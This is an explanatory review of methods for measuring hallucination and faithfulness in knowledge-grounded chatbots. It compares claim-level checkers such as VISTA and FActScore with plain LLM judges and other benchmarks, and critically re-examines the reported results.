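Several of the combined metrics include an LLM judge, a large language model that needs no special training. It receives the source, the reply and written instructions, and returns a verdict. A developer can ask it for one verdict on the whole reply, or have it split the reply into claims and check each one.

### One verdict or a list of claims

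Suppose a user mentions being an accountant, and the source says that the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli established modern accounting in 1494. The chatbot replies, "I love accounting! Luca Pacioli founded the modern field in 1494, after one of his trading ships sank." The reply mixes an opinion, a fact from the source and an invented detail.

To give a single verdict, the judge reads the conversation, the source and the reply together. Lewis and colleagues' prompt defines a reply as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that the documents neither state nor imply. The judge should therefore answer "hallucinated" because of the ship, and add a short explanation. It would give the same label to an entirely invented reply.

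The best-known method for checking single claims is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for long texts such as biographies. It scores a text by the share of its claims that a trusted source supports. VISTA, which Lewis and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2026, also lists claims but sorts the unsupported ones by type.

| Claim in the reply | FActScore | VISTA |
|---|---|---|
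| The chatbot loves accounting | Not supported | Out of scope |
| Pacioli founded the modern field | Supported | Verified |
| He founded it in 1494 | Supported | Verified |
| One of his trading ships had sunk before then | Not supported | Lacking evidence |

The FActScore is 2/4 = 0.50. Without the claim about the ship, it would be 2/3 = 0.67 rather than 1, because the opinion counts as an error. The score also depends on how the model divides the reply. If the model lists "Pacioli owned trading ships" as a separate claim, the score falls to 2/5 = 0.40, although the reply hasn't changed.

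Checking claims takes more computation. VISTA runs the language model once to list the claims, once to check each claim, and once more to sort each unsupported one, so this short reply needs seven runs instead of one. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, checking a whole conversation took between ten seconds and three minutes, depending on the model.

### How VISTA follows a conversation

1. A language model reads the conversation so far and lists every claim in the new reply. The prompt tells it to replace pronouns with names and to list anything the reply takes for granted. "I didn't know that RDJ was in that movie" therefore yields the claim that Robert Downey Jr. was in *Iron Man*.
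2. For each claim, the model sees the source and a running list of claims from earlier turns. It labels the claim "verified" or "unverifiable".
3. The model sorts each unverifiable claim into one of the four categories below.
4. VISTA adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the running list for the next turn.

| Category | Meaning | Example from the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | An opinion, personal experience or conversational remark | The speaker's favourite painter is Monet |
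| Contradicted | The source says otherwise | A science park is indoors, when the source describes it as outdoors |
| Lacking evidence | A factual claim that the source doesn't settle | The Cleveland Guardians are Ohio's only baseball team |
| Abstention | An admission of ignorance or a refusal | The speaker doesn't know how many dog breeds there are |

The running list helps when a reply refers to something the chatbot said earlier. In one conversation, the speaker said that people called Elvis the king of rock and roll, and later compared him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The source for the later reply covered only Jackson, but VISTA could verify the part about Elvis because the earlier claim was on the list.

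The same list can also preserve mistakes. If the model wrongly accepts an invented fact in one turn, it then treats that fact as evidence if the chatbot repeats it in the next. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that early errors can spread this way.

### VISTA against FActScore and a plain judge

Lewis and colleagues compared the three methods on 500 replies from AIS, 500 from BEGIN, 2,229 from FaithDial and 639 from FADE, whose conversations draw on a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) instead of a passage of text. They ran each method with eight language models, and improved FActScore for dialogue by removing the step that first splits replies into sentences. With DeepSeek on FaithDial, that step had lowered FActScore's result by 11.7 points.

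The benchmarks have only two labels, so VISTA rejected a reply if any claim in it was unverifiable, whatever the reason. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of VISTA, FActScore and the plain judge, in that order.

| Model | AIS | BEGIN | FaithDial | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2 / 59.2 / 57.4 | 87.2 / 71.0 / 70.0 | 79.5 / 67.0 / 64.7 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 / 56.8 / 56.8 | 83.2 / 65.8 / 70.4 | 80.0 / 62.8 / 60.4 | 64.2 / 55.9 / 61.8 |
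| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 / 58.8 / 53.2 | 84.6 / 59.8 / 70.8 | 81.7 / 63.8 / 55.5 | 65.3 / 57.8 / 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.4 / 56.0 / 55.8 | 77.4 / 53.0 / 79.0 | 72.4 / 54.6 / 72.9 | 65.1 / 56.7 / 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 / 51.6 / 51.8 | 73.8 / 53.8 / 61.0 | 65.2 / 54.6 / 48.2 | 62.4 / 54.9 / 45.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.4 / 53.2 / 46.4 | 80.6 / 64.4 / 46.8 | 75.7 / 58.4 / 35.9 | 64.8 / 57.3 / 47.7 |
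| Qwen3 8B | 63.6 / 56.2 / 53.2 | 80.6 / 64.4 / 70.2 | 75.1 / 58.2 / 56.5 | 64.8 / 56.2 / 57.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.6 / 52.6 / 48.8 | 72.0 / 53.8 / 57.4 | 72.0 / 48.4 / 46.4 | 66.0 / 45.9 / 41.6 |

VISTA scored highest in 30 of the 32 cells. Its lead was large on BEGIN and FaithDial but often small on AIS, where no method scored above 64.4%. The paper's text describes all the differences as statistically significant, but nine of the 64 comparisons in its appendix are not, including both comparisons for GPT-5 on AIS.

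The table also lacks a baseline. *FaithDial* found that about 62% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were partly or wholly hallucinated. If the 2,229 FaithDial replies have a similar mix, a program that rejected every reply would be right about 62% of the time. Eleven of the 16 FActScore and judge results on FaithDial are lower than that. Qwen3 32B scored 35.9% as a plain judge, close to the 38% that a program would get by accepting every reply.

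The judge's instructions may partly explain such lenient verdicts. These benchmarks usually count an opinion as unsupported, and so did VISTA in this test. Lewis and colleagues write that they told the judge to do the same, but the prompt in their appendix mentions only factual claims. A judge that followed this prompt would accept "I love accounting! Luca Pacioli founded the modern field in 1494", and the benchmark would count that verdict as a mistake. So some of VISTA's lead probably comes from applying the benchmarks' rules rather than from detecting more invented facts.

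Examples in the prompt also matter a great deal. Lewis and colleagues removed parts of VISTA one at a time, using DeepSeek on FaithDial:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 81.7% |
| Without the running list of claims | 81.7% |
| Without the conversation when listing claims | 77.2% |
| Without examples in the prompts | 70.2% |

The plain judge, which scored 55.5% in the same setting, had no examples. Giving it a few labelled replies would take much less work than checking every claim, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would do with them.

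The running list made no difference here, probably because most replies in FaithDial depend only on the current source. The benchmark's annotators also checked replies against that source alone, so using earlier turns does little to raise a method's score.

### What people found when they checked the claims

Three linguistics students independently labelled the claims in 227 of the replies. DeepSeek drafted the list of claims, which each student could correct before labelling. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for the claims their lists had in common.

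Lewis and colleagues conclude that splitting replies into claims improves agreement. But no comparison group labelled whole replies under the same instructions, and all three students started from the same draft. The AIS annotators reached an alpha of 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia without splitting replies.

The students' labels also show which mistakes VISTA makes. The last column below, calculated from the paper's confusion matrices, shows how often each model accepted one of the 213 factual claims that the students labelled "lacking evidence".

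| Model running VISTA | Whole replies correct | Single claims correct (five labels) | Unsupported facts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 81.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.5% | 79.7% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 75.7% | 28% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.9% | 72.3% | 37% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.3% | 68.7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 70.4% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.1% | 65.4% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.7% | 69.8% | 48% |
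| Always the most common label | 83.3% | 47.1% | |

The high figures for whole replies are less impressive when compared with the last row. Most of these replies contained something unverifiable, so rejecting all of them would have been right 83.3% of the time. VISTA can also reject a reply for the wrong reason. If it accepts the claim about Pacioli's sunken ship but labels "I love accounting" out of scope, it still rejects the reply, and the verdict counts as correct.

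Even GPT-5 accepted about one unsupported fact in five, and half of the models accepted more than 40%. This error matters most to someone looking for hallucinations, and accuracy on whole replies does not show it.

The students disagreed with the benchmarks' original labels on 60 of the 227 replies. In 52 cases, the original label accepted a reply that the students considered unverifiable. Of these replies, 34 contained an unsupported or contradicted fact, and 18 contained an opinion or expressed uncertainty. The original labels therefore did not consistently follow the benchmarks' strict rules on opinions.

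In six of the other eight cases, the earlier conversation supported a reply that the benchmark's original annotators had rejected. One reply said that "the EDM-pop duo" had its breakthrough with a 2014 song. The annotators may have been unsure which duo it meant, but the earlier conversation was about the Chainsmokers.

The true rate of disagreement may be lower than these 60 cases suggest. Lewis and colleagues picked 40 of the 140 conversations because DeepSeek had found contradictions or abstentions in them, and such replies are probably harder to label. They also note that their instructions differed from the original ones, which could explain some of the stricter verdicts.

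### Contradictions between turns

A chatbot can report every source correctly and still contradict what it said two turns earlier. Lewis and colleagues tested how well such contradictions can be detected, using 500 conversations from a collection of contradictory replies. Half of the conversations contained a contradiction. The conversations have no source text, so the test measures consistency between turns rather than faithfulness. The table gives F1 for finding the contradictions.

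| Model | Standard VISTA | VISTA with the full conversation | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Standard VISTA often failed because claims taken one at a time lose the context that makes them contradict each other. For example, "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" could both be true if there were two brothers, but the conversation made it obvious that there was only one. Giving the models the whole conversation in the second and third steps helped all of them, GPT-5 the most.

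The running list helped here, unlike on FaithDial. When Lewis and colleagues removed it from the version with the full conversation, DeepSeek's F1 fell from 72.7 to 50.0, although GPT-5's fell by only one point. With GPT-5, a plain judge still did better than VISTA. The plain judge also had the higher F1 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only because that model called almost everything a contradiction, and flagging all 500 conversations would have given an F1 of 66.7.

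In a test of abstentions, VISTA, run with DeepSeek, correctly classified 90.6% of 500 responses to requests that a model should either answer or decline. Some of its errors came from the first step, which lists the claims in a reply. When a chatbot refused to hand over people's passwords, the list included several statements about privacy but left out the refusal.

### How far to trust the judge

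Other experiments support the idea that judges need examples. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) present FaithJudge, a judge that is given hallucinations annotated by people, and report that these examples substantially improve automatic evaluation. They did the work at Vectara, which sells tools of this kind and has published a ranking of models by hallucination rate since 2023. FaithJudge covers summaries, question answering and text written from data, so its accuracy on conversation is unknown.

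A judge can also favour particular chatbots. It's tempting to test for this by checking whether a model gives its own answers higher scores than those of its rivals, but its answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations by using human ratings as a measure of quality. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if another model from its family did)

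where γ is the bias towards the judge's own answers and λ is the bias towards its relatives. In their illustration, b is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and a is zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives a rival's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.65.

They applied this to 5,364 answers and summaries from nine models. Trained raters and the same nine models scored them on six qualities, including faithfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, and Llama 3 8B was biased against itself. The judges' average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a small bias could change which model ranks first.

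These estimates combine all six qualities, and the researchers note that the bias may differ between them. Checking a reply against a short source depends less on taste than rating its helpfulness does, so the bias could well be smaller for faithfulness. It can't have distorted Lewis and colleagues' results on BEGIN, because they used replies written by GPT-2 and T5. It is a risk when a developer uses GPT-4o to compare GPT-4o's replies with a competing model's.

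The data used to test judges also has weaknesses. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have, and reports that no existing benchmark has them all. Very few use long sources, partly because length makes human annotation harder. None supplies realistic labelling errors, which would show how well a detector performs when its training data is imperfect.

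*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with long sources and three sets of deliberately flawed labels. On this and similar benchmarks, existing detectors were far from perfect, and a plain LLM judge was competitive with more elaborate methods. The paper contrasts this with earlier reports that found such judges weaker. It also reports that label errors significantly harm detection when they depend on the text, as human mistakes tend to, rather than being scattered at random.

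A plain judge may be good enough for factual answers but need clearer rules, or a list of claims, for conversation. That could explain why it was competitive on TRIVIA+, which isn't a collection of small talk, but did poorly against VISTA in tests where it lost points over opinions.

### Inferences that go beyond the source

All of these methods work best when a reply restates facts, but current chatbots also explain, evaluate and draw conclusions. For example, a source might state that a shop selling alcohol requires customers to be over 21 or to come with an adult over 25. If a chatbot adds that this policy helps keep alcohol from underage customers, the source supports the inference without stating it.

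Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, call such sentences cognitive statements and distinguish them from factual statements, which restate the source. They used GPT-4 to write most of a set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages, and had people label 2,516 sentences from 179 of the conversations. The test measures faithfulness to a given source, not truth.

Annotators judged cognitive statements by three increasingly strict questions, which Tang and colleagues adapted from how courts treat circumstantial evidence. They asked whether a statement is plausible, then whether the source supports it, and then whether it is the only reasonable conclusion, stopping as soon as an answer was no.

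| Label | Plausible | Supported by the source | Only reasonable conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | No | | | A station has a "modern and minimalist" design, when the source doesn't describe its style |
| Speculative | Yes | No | | Leaving professional football can be hard, when the source only recounts a player's career and later arrest |
| Reliable | Yes | Yes | No | A highway serving several communities is an "important" route |
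| Unequivocal | Yes | Yes | Yes | The shop's age rule helps to keep alcohol from underage customers |

Asking annotators the questions in order, instead of having them choose a label directly, raised their agreement from 91.5% to 96.2%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

The annotators found no support for 13.9% of the factual statements. Tang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 64.8% for cognitive statements, which includes the 62.2% that were speculative and the 2.6% that were misleading. If plausible remarks like the one about life after football are acceptable, the relevant rate is 2.6%.

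Cognitive statements also rose from 15% of statements in the first turn to 50% in the last, and hallucinations of both kinds increased. A benchmark limited to opening replies would therefore underestimate how much a chatbot speculates.

Detectors trained on factual errors did badly on this material. Tang and colleagues tested one from RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of annotated answers, and it had an F1 of 45.3 for factual hallucinations and 11.2 for cognitive ones. GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 46.8 and 66.0. Its scores rose to 82.5 and 81.9 when they gave it correct and incorrect labels for similar sentences, ran it five times on each item and took the majority verdict. This is further evidence that examples help.

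However, the second of these figures needs a baseline. If it covers only cognitive statements, of which 64.8% counted as hallucinated, flagging every one would already give an F1 of about 2 × 0.648 / 1.648 = 79%. Flagging every factual statement would give only about 24%, so the gain on factual statements is much more convincing.

Tang and colleagues used the improved GPT-4 judge to compare five chatbots, all now several generations old. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate on cognitive statements, at 60.1%, while Gemini-Pro had 79.9%. But GPT-4 was judging its own replies, and nobody checked this ranking for the bias that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

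### Conversations without a given source

DiaHalu, another benchmark for whole conversations, from 2024, tests whether models can detect hallucinated content in human-annotated dialogues, according to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). Like BEGIN, it evaluates the detector, not the chatbot. Fan and colleagues instead wanted to test chatbots on open-ended conversations, where no one has prepared the correct answers.

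The HalluHard benchmark starts from 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The chatbot receives no source but is instructed to cite one for every factual claim.

The judge extracts claims with their citations and searches the web for the cited works. It can open full web pages and PDFs, and search up to five times if it hasn't found enough evidence. A claim passes only if the cited work exists as described and supports what the chatbot said about it. In one failure, a model cited a real paper about the question-answering benchmark SimpleQA, but said the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

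The chatbot chooses its own source, and a true claim fails if the citation is wrong, so this test measures neither truth alone nor faithfulness to a given text. Programming replies have no citations to check. The judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist, which is a matter of fact.

To validate the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers.

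| Comparison | Agreement that the cited work exists as described | Agreement that it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with both people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an earlier judge that reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The gap between the first two judges on support is only about four claims, too few to show which is better. The advantage over SAFE is larger. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong, SAFE erred because it had too little of the cited text. In a second check, a person agreed with 86% of the judge's decisions about support on 100 legal claims.

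The judge was sometimes too strict. The human annotator accepted a citation that gave an article's pages as 637–644, but the judge rejected it because the article ends on page 645. Errors like this inflate the hallucination rate, though they can't account for most of it.

Of the models tested, which date from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, with an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. Without search its rate was 60.0%. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the figures were 38.2% and 53.8%. On research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately:

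| Model | Wrong or missing source | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, the models rarely invented references, but they still often misreported real ones. At least 22% of Claude's claims and 45% of GPT-5.2's cited a real work that didn't support them (the second column minus the first). Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they may have described papers after seeing very little of the text.

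Hallucination rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine, but fell for programming, perhaps because follow-up questions narrowed the task to fixing a single function. On research questions, models repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answer in later answers, depending on the model.

Fan and colleagues defend supplying no source by arguing that faithfulness to a given text partly measures how well a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact from memory may simply have ignored the request to use only the document. This is a fair objection if the aim is to measure a model's tendency to make things up. But a company whose chatbot answers from its own files still needs to know about the extra fact, because the customer will assume it came from those files.

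## Does a high faithfulness score mean a good reply?

A chatbot that makes no unsupported statements can still be a poor one, because a reply can repeat the source word for word without answering the user's question. The human wizards in Wizard of Wikipedia tended to have the opposite problem. They responded to what the user said but added things that the source didn't support.

### An audit of human replies

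*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people go beyond their sources. Two linguists labelled 200 replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia training data and judged 62.0% of them wholly or partly unsupported, with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89). Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 replies and judged 74.4% of them unsupported. Kappa was 0.75 on a set of 500 replies that three workers each labelled. The crowdworkers were probably stricter than the linguists, because the 12.4-point gap is well above the standard error of about 3.4 points for the 200 replies.

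The annotators also recorded what kind of remark each reply was. "Disclosure", meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences, made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Many of the others were factual statements that the source didn't contain.

One conversation about surfing contains both kinds. According to the source, suitable waves occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. The wizard mentioned a nearby hidden cove with great waves, which is disclosure, and added that suitable waves are found mainly in the Pacific, which isn't in the source.

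### Faulty data or ordinary conversation

Dziri, Milton and colleagues treat these results as a problem with the data. They argue that crowdworkers had little incentive to stay close to the source, and that some ignored it or played a fictional character. A chatbot trained on such replies learns to do the same. The wizard may have lived near a cove, but the claim is false when a chatbot makes it.

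However, Dinan and colleagues had asked the wizards to be engaging and not to parrot the source. The sentence was there to help them, and nobody told them to use only what it contained. The audit itself describes sharing thoughts and feelings as natural in conversation, yet under its rules most friendly conversations between well-informed people would contain many hallucinations.

Both readings seem partly right. The dataset plausibly records how people talk, but it is a poor example for a chatbot to learn from, since a chatbot has no experiences to share. The unsupported facts are harder to excuse than the personal remarks, because a listener who wants to learn can't tell which facts came from Wikipedia. But the audit doesn't show how many of the unsupported facts were false.

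### Supported but uncooperative

The same linguists labelled 200 replies from each of three models. GPT-2 and DoHA had learned only to imitate the human replies, while CTRL had also learned to stay close to the source. A supported reply counted as "uncooperative" if it was misleading or didn't fit the conversation. Almost all the remaining replies were generic.

| Who wrote the replies (Wizard of Wikipedia) | Hallucinated | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
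|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2 hallucinated more often than the people whose replies it was trained on, with an overall rate 19.2 points higher. The paper's text mislabels this as the increase in *full* hallucination, meaning replies with no supported content. The share of those replies rose much more, from 19.7% to 66.0%. Dziri, Milton and colleagues suspect that picking words partly at random contributed to this.

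CTRL had by far the highest share of supported replies, 61.5% against 32.6% for the human wizards, but about two thirds of its supported replies were uncooperative. Most of these copied much or all of the source without adapting it to the conversation. Replies that were both supported and cooperative made up 19.5% of CTRL's total and 24.1% of the human wizards', a difference small enough to be due to chance.

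CTRL's remaining hallucinations were mainly factual statements, because its training discouraged personal pronouns, whereas those of GPT-2 and DoHA were mainly personal. About half of the hallucinations in the human replies were personal too. CTRL may therefore have reduced unsupported facts much less than the fall from 62.0% to 36.0% suggests.

On the datasets with longer sources, CTRL hallucinated about as often as people did (67.0% against 66.5% on CMU-DoG, and 65.2% against 63.9% on Topical-Chat). But it was uncooperative far more often than people were (17.0% against 4.1% on CMU-DoG, and 20.7% against 0.5% on Topical-Chat).

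### How FaithDial rewrote the conversations

FaithDial was an attempt to fix the data instead of the model. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues define a reply uₙ, given a conversation history H and source texts Kₙ, as faithful if

there is a non-empty subset Γₙ of Kₙ such that Γₙ ⊨ uₙ

The symbol ⊨ means that uₙ must be true whenever everything in Γₙ is true. Copying the source always meets this condition, because any text follows from itself. The definition includes the history H, but the condition doesn't use it, so a reply can be faithful whatever the user asked. Read literally, the definition also excludes "I'm just your virtual bot", which no encyclopedia sentence implies, so the annotators must have applied it more loosely.

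Workers rewriting the replies had to do more than make them faithful. They had to phrase the information conversationally and could add questions to keep the user talking. A wizard who admitted not knowing an answer still had to offer information from the source. Workers also repaired replies that were supported by the source but uncooperative, and added content to generic ones.

They also edited 28.1% of the users' messages, because some no longer made sense after the wizard's reply changed. In the surfing conversation, the user originally asked where the wizard liked to surf. In the new version, the user asks whether there are any waves outside the ocean, which is what the next source sentence covers. Edits like this make it easier for the wizard to be both faithful and helpful than it would be with a real user.

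Training on the new conversations raised every model's Q² score and lowered the hallucination rate measured by the critic trained on FaithDial. For GPT-2, Q² rose from 51.4 to 69.8, and the hallucination rate fell from 60.1% to 5.8%. The critic underestimates this rate for models trained on FaithDial, but human judges also found a large improvement.

The judges then rated the faithful replies from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, abstractiveness and engagingness. A cooperative reply fits the previous message and is helpful, an abstractive reply uses the source in a new way, and an engaging reply moves the conversation forward.

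| Model | Training data | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| T5 with CTRL | Wizard of Wikipedia | 44.2% | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| T5 with CTRL | FaithDial | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| T5 with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

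An average of 0.92 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so the paper must have misreported the scale or the average. The comparisons between models are probably still informative.

The last three models hallucinated at nearly the same rate, but the one with CTRL scored more than a point lower on cooperativeness than the other two. It also had the highest Knowledge F1 and Q² of all the models trained only on FaithDial. A developer using either metric to choose among the three would therefore have picked the least cooperative one.

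Faithfulness and the other qualities can improve together, as they did in the InfoNCE model. The model also responded appropriately to 83.2% of 200 questions that couldn't be answered from the source, compared with 33.3% for a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

The results were more mixed on other datasets. On Topical-Chat, training on FaithDial rather than on Topical-Chat cut hallucinations from 71.4% to 41.0%, but cooperativeness fell from 3.53 to 3.07 and engagingness from 2.56 to 2.20. On CMU-DoG, cooperativeness fell slightly, from 3.43 to 3.29, while engagingness rose from 1.57 to 2.14.

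### Models that ignore the conversation

By 2023, the critic was flagging only 0.3% of the replies from a newer model trained on FaithDial. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) suspected in *CHARP* that such models had learned to restate the source whatever the user said. They attribute this to annotation artifacts, patterns in the data that come from how the annotators worked. FaithDial's wizards present the source's information even when it doesn't answer the user's question, so a model can do well in training by always presenting it.

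To test this, Ghaddar and colleagues hid the conversation from a FaithDial-trained version of GODEL, a T5 model with extra training on dialogue. Its BLEU score against the human reply fell only from 15.5 to 13.1, and its faithfulness scores improved even though it couldn't see the user's question. The share of replies the critic flagged as hallucinated fell from 0.3% to zero, and the similarity between reply and source rose from 80.5 to 82.1.

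They then built a test called CHARP by editing 1,080 examples from FaithDial. Each source contains one fact that answers the user and one that doesn't. In one conversation, the user says early on that their sister works for a bakery in France, and later asks which other country would offer her good opportunities. The source gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany, and the correct reply suggests Germany.

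Each example has an easy version, in which the last message mentions France and the model can answer without the earlier conversation. The hard version leaves France out of the last message, so the model has to use the earlier conversation to identify where the sister works. A FLAN-T5 model trained on FaithDial mentioned only Germany in the easy version but repeated the figures for both countries in the hard one.

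Annotators judged whether each reply properly addressed the user's message. The last three rows in the table are for models that saw three examples in their prompt and were not trained on FaithDial.

| Model | Flagged by the critic, hard version | Correct, hard version | Correct, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GODEL, trained on FaithDial | 0.6% | 13% | 21% |
| FLAN-T5, trained on FaithDial | 1.9% | 10% | 23% |
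| Llama 2 7B, trained on FaithDial | 3.7% | 27% | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B, with examples | 54.0% | 13% | 26% |
| Mixtral, with examples | 16.3% | 64% | 71% |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 22.8% | 56% | 66% |

The critic rates GODEL above ChatGPT, although ChatGPT answered correctly more than four times as often. It also flagged 16.0% of the correct replies that the annotators wrote themselves. The critic's only inputs are the source and the reply, so its ratings can't reflect which of the two facts the user needed. About two thirds of the replies from GODEL and FLAN-T5 gave either both facts or only the irrelevant one. These replies are all faithful because everything in them comes from the source.

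CHARP is strong evidence that the critic misses irrelevant replies. It is weaker evidence that FaithDial taught the models to ignore the conversation, because the models also failed most of the easy examples, which don't depend on earlier messages. Ghaddar and colleagues write that poor results on the easy version would suggest a mismatch between CHARP and the training data. FaithDial's sources weren't designed to include a distracting fact, so the models may never have learned to choose between two facts.

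The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Llama 2, because they are the same size. Training on FaithDial raised the share of correct replies on the hard version from 13% to 27%. It also seems to have replaced one kind of failure with another. Without the training, 37% of replies answered the user but added information from outside the source, and 32% were wrong in more serious ways. With it, these errors almost disappeared, but 35% of replies repeated the whole source and 19% gave only the irrelevant fact.

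GPT-4-turbo did much better than the critic as a judge. Its sorting of replies into categories agreed with the annotators' at a kappa between 0.84 and 0.92, depending on which model wrote the replies. Unlike the critic, it was given the whole conversation and a correct reply, so the test doesn't establish how well it would do without a correct reply.

### Relevance against faithfulness

Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, tested whether a model can become more faithful just by relying less on what the user said. They measured faithfulness with an entailment model. They measured specificity, their term for how well a reply fits the conversation, by the probability assigned to the reply by DialoGPT, a chatbot that isn't given the source.

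When words were deleted from the conversation given to a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, the faithfulness score rose and the specificity score fell. Deleting words from the source had the opposite effect. Either score is therefore easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A chatbot could get the best faithfulness score by only copying its source, or the best specificity score by ignoring it.

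The trade-off was smaller in the human ratings than in the automatic scores. Three annotators rated each of 100 replies per model, and the table gives both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Faithfulness, automatic | Faithfulness, people | Specificity, automatic | Specificity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.639 | 0.880 | 0.385 | 0.761 |
| T5 with controls for faithfulness | 0.862 | 0.907 | 0.297 | 0.718 |

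In the human ratings, the difference in faithfulness is less than one standard error, and the difference in specificity is just under two. The differences are in the same direction as in the automatic scores, but a larger sample might show almost no trade-off between these two models.

Chawla and colleagues also had a model plan the keywords of its reply before writing it, and used an editing program to revise the plan to raise both automatic scores. The combined automatic score rose from 0.455 to 0.479, but the combined human score fell slightly, from 0.822 to 0.811. In one example, the edit removed "i'm not sure, but i do know that" from a reply about the length of iguanas. The new reply began "yes they can range in length" and was blander. DialoGPT assigns higher probability to short, bland replies, so the edits may have raised the specificity score without making the replies more relevant.

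### Copying and expressiveness

Reducing hallucinations can make a chatbot copy more from its sources. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) trained a copy of their model on hallucinated replies and subtracted the resulting parameter changes from the original model. They found that this alone could increase copying, so they trained another copy on replies that reworded their sources and added those parameter changes to the model.

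Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, examine how a model picks each word. They call a reply expressive if it engages with the conversation, works the source in naturally and varies its language. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, while top-k sampling picks at random from the most probable ones (50 in their tests). The table gives their results on FaithDial. A trained judge model classifies replies as faithful or not, and the diversity score is higher when replies repeat words and phrases less often.

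| Model | Faithful, greedy | Faithful, sampling | Diversity, greedy | Diversity, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.9% | 75.3% | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.5% | 85.4% | 37.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2% | 88.7% | 36.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.9% | 91.6% | 37.8 | 38.5 |

Sampling lowered Llama 2's faithfulness by more than 11 percentage points but barely lowered the largest Qwen model's. It also added little diversity to that model's replies, probably because larger models assign a higher probability to their top choice for the next word, so sampling changes fewer words. This part of the trade-off may matter less for current chatbots, most of which are far larger.

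The method that Yang and colleagues propose, CoDe, runs the model with and without the source at every word and combines the results:

combined score = α × score with the source + (1 − α) × score without it

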